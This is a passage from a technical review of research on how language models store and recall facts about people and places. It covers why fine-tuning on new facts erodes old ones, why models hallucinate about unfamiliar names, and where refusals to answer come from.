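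Their explanation is that the MLP layers can't efficiently store a person's birthplace until attention connects the position of the answer to the name. Before that, the correction from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words. Attention to the name rose during the plateau, which fits this account, but the snapshot experiment is stronger evidence because it tests the effect of changing the attention patterns.

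The same attention circuit works for every person, so a model can build it on a few people and then use it for the rest. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned the rare people slowly. Training first on a subset of the population and then on everyone worked better, reaching 94.9% accuracy with 128,000 people. As a check that the gain didn't come simply from having fewer people to learn, another model trained on only 83,000 people throughout. It reached 97.7% accuracy on that group, or only 63.3% across the full population.

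### Facts that a question can't reach

Repetition doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and then asked about the other half. The wording and order of the biographies made an enormous difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
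|---|---|
| One text, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had memorised the biographies. They were trained on each one 540 times and could reproduce the attributes in their original context almost perfectly. Larger models, longer training and a wide range of fine-tuning settings all failed to solve the problem.

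In models trained on one fixed text per person, a probe at the person's name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, close to guessing. The employer became readable just before it appeared in the text. These models had apparently linked the employer to everything that preceded it, such as the birth date and the university, so a question that gave only the name lacked most of the information needed to recall it. In models trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could read nearly all the attributes at the name.

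Models can learn to do this from other people's biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Zucchet and colleagues think the shared attention circuit partly explains this. Ordinary encyclopaedic text and books didn't have the same effect, so the extra text has to resemble the biographies. Adding questions about half of the people to the initial training also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even when every person had only one fixed biography.

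The same experiment can be used to separate familiarity from recall. If a model has seen a person's single biography hundreds of times, it has met the name often but can retrieve almost none of the facts when asked. If a recognition signal were strong for such people, it would be tracking exposure to the name rather than the ability to answer.

### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. For these people, the model should predict each attribute value according to how common it is in the population, and during the plateau it did. Soon after the model began to learn about individuals, its error on people it had not seen rose above that baseline, which means it was confidently predicting wrong values.

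Confidence about a stranger raises the model's average error. Suppose the model gives one of 100 subjects a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other 99. For a stranger, the favoured subject is right only once in 100 cases, and the average error is about 5.2, compared with 4.6 for giving every subject the same probability. Training never corrects this overconfidence, as with the networks that memorised random labels.

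The model was still less confident about people it hadn't seen in training than about those it had. It gave its top answer a lower probability and spread the rest more widely. Pretraining on only true statements had therefore produced a rough recognition signal along with the false answers. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the gap in confidence might shrink if more people shared the same number of neurons, since the keys for different names would lie closer together. They didn't test this, but the interference calculations for associative memories predict it.

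### New facts damage old ones

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, some of which contain facts the model doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a common conjecture that this teaches the model to make things up. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, and gave it ten different prompts for each fact. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, and they counted the fact as unknown if none of these responses contained it.

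The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to state known ones. If training stopped early, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned hardly any of them. With longer training, accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples learned. When half the training examples are unknown, the researchers' linear fit gives a test accuracy of about 41% if the model learns only the known half and about 36% if it learns them all.

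Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. Between the early stopping point and the end of training, accuracy on facts the model had originally known well dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. When the training set contained only well-known facts, accuracy on such facts stayed above 98%.

Zucchet and colleagues found the same damage in their synthetic setting. Fine-tuning on new people ruined recall of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the old people helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny MLP with no attention reproduced the effect, so the damage seems to be to the stored associations themselves. More training on people the model had already seen, but rarely, was harmless and raised accuracy on them from around 50% to nearly 70%.

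Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) explain why some new facts do more harm than others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, open models from 2024 with up to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts.

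The researchers then taught the model invented places. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. A million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points, while the same number of codes lowered it by no more than 4. Names that mixed real fragments with pieces of code fell in between. With 10,000 new facts, the more a group's internal vectors resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot:

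| Type of name | Average similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A linear associative memory behaves in much the same way. If training teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, one small update changes the score of each country $y$ for Milan by

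$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\; u_y \cdot (u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\;\, (k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k$ is the key for a place, $u_y$ is the output direction for a country, and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor determines how much the update affects Milan. If the two keys are perpendicular, Milan is unaffected. Kaplan and colleagues present this as a qualitative account that predicts which names cause more forgetting, but not how much forgetting they cause.

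The result counts against two simpler explanations. If the model had run out of storage, a million codes should have done as much damage as a million realistic names. If fine-tuning on unknown facts had simply taught the model to invent answers, the codes should have had the same effect. The second argument is limited, because both this study and Gekhman and colleagues' measured whether the model still correctly answered questions it could once answer, not whether it had become less likely to answer "I don't know".

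Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. When they instead trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. Training only the MLP layers did as much damage as training everything. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, where standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak.

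### Learning to use facts without changing them

The attention-only result suggests that a model can learn to use its stored facts in a new way without changing them. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* that this is possible in a one-layer transformer. They wrote the facts into its MLP layer, froze that layer, and trained only the attention between positions.

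Suppose the MLP stores where three people were born and where they work:

| Person | Born in | Works in |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Boston | New York |
| Alice | New York | Boston |
| Bob | Chicago | San Francisco |

The prompt contains "Jack, Boston" and "Alice, New York", followed by Bob's name. To answer with Bob's birthplace, "Chicago", the model has to infer that the examples are birthplaces. If attention weights the four example words equally, the MLP receives the sum of Jack, Boston, Alice and New York. It would receive the same sum from a prompt about workplaces if Jack worked in New York and Alice in Boston, so the model can't tell the two relations apart.

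Fine-tuning solves this by giving one pair more weight than the other. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the weights on Jack and Boston, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ those on Alice and New York, the score of "born in" exceeds that of "works in" by an amount proportional to

$$(v_1 - v_3)(v_2 - v_4).$$

This is zero when the weights are equal, but with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 it is positive, and the model picks the right relation. The model then combines that relation with Bob to retrieve Chicago.

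The number of training examples that the proof requires grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects, and eight examples were often enough in experiments. The model doesn't have to see most of the subjects in fine-tuning because it learns a procedure that works for all of them.

The theorem shows that a few examples can be enough to teach a model to use what it has stored, which also matters for teaching it to abstain. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves stored facts unchanged, because Huang and colleagues froze the memory, including in their experiments with a trained MLP. They also supplied the correct relation as an intermediate step in training, without which this restricted model could not have exceeded one-third accuracy.

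### Where refusals come from

Pretraining gives a model little direct practice at rejecting. Ordinary text rarely labels a claim as false, and a page about an obscure person normally states facts about them. Writers sometimes say that a person's birthplace is unknown, but that usually means nobody knows it, not that a particular language model hasn't stored it.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know an answer, or it can teach it to guess. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about the birthplaces of people it doesn't recognise. Example answers that name a city train the model to produce a specific city after an unfamiliar name, while answers of "I don't know" train it to abstain. The same answer about the same person can reinforce recall in one model and guessing in another, depending on what each has stored. Rewards given after fine-tuning can also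 favour guessing, as benchmarks do.

Teaching a model to abstain on unfamiliar people can also affect its answers about people it knows. In the associative-memory formula, an unfamiliar person takes the place of Bergadena and "I don't know" takes the place of Greece. Each example then pushes familiar names slightly towards abstention, in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the unfamiliar person's. If each push changed a familiar name's score by 0.001, the pushes from ten thousand examples with unrelated answers would largely cancel, leaving a change of about 0.1. Ten thousand examples with the same answer would add up to as much as 10, although the pushes shrink once the model has learned to abstain.

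Training therefore also needs questions about familiar people, with real answers, so that the model learns to answer them instead of refusing. The result could be a general tendency to refuse that familiar names suppress, which is what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is only a possible origin for the circuit, because they studied the finished model and not its training.

### Whether chat training reuses an existing signal

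Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2's chat version with directions from its base model. This suggests a simpler explanation, in which pretraining creates the recognition signal and chat training only connects it to refusals.

Several other results fit this account. Zucchet and colleagues' model had a confidence gap between known and unknown people before any fine-tuning, so some kind of signal can form without abstention training. Huang and colleagues' theorem makes it plausible that a small amount of fine-tuning could connect an existing signal to a new response, though their model never had to abstain. Claude guessed a sport for Michael Batkin in plain text but apologised in a conversation, which is the format used in chat training.

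Refusal training provides perhaps the most telling evidence. Cheang and colleagues' models were much worse at learning to decline questions where a strong association with the subject had led to the wrong answer. This is expected if the training relied on familiarity. If it had instead created a new detector for the model's own mistakes, that detector should have caught these errors too. However, these errors may be hard to detect by any method.

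But steering a chat model with a base-model direction is weaker evidence for reuse than it appears, because chat training starts from the base model's weights and may change them only slightly, so most directions will survive whether or not refusals depend on them. The direction's link to refusal-like text might also predate chat training, if it already promoted phrases like "little is known about" in the base model. In Che and Li's tests at natural strengths, an average direction also explained more of Gemma's abstentions than the unknown latent did, so chat training may have connected refusals to a broader signal that includes this latent.

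Nor does the connection form automatically, since the chat model that Galeone and colleagues tested often invented answers despite a clear internal signal.

Researchers could test directly whether chat training reuses the base model's recognition signal by following one model through that training. They would identify the recognition direction in the base model, then measure at several checkpoints how much shifting activations along that same direction by a naturally occurring amount changes the probability of refusal. If chat training reuses the signal, the direction should separate known from unknown names about as well as before, while its effect on refusals grows. Researchers could also repeat the training with the direction removed throughout. If the model still learned to refuse unfamiliar names just as quickly, it would not have needed the original signal.
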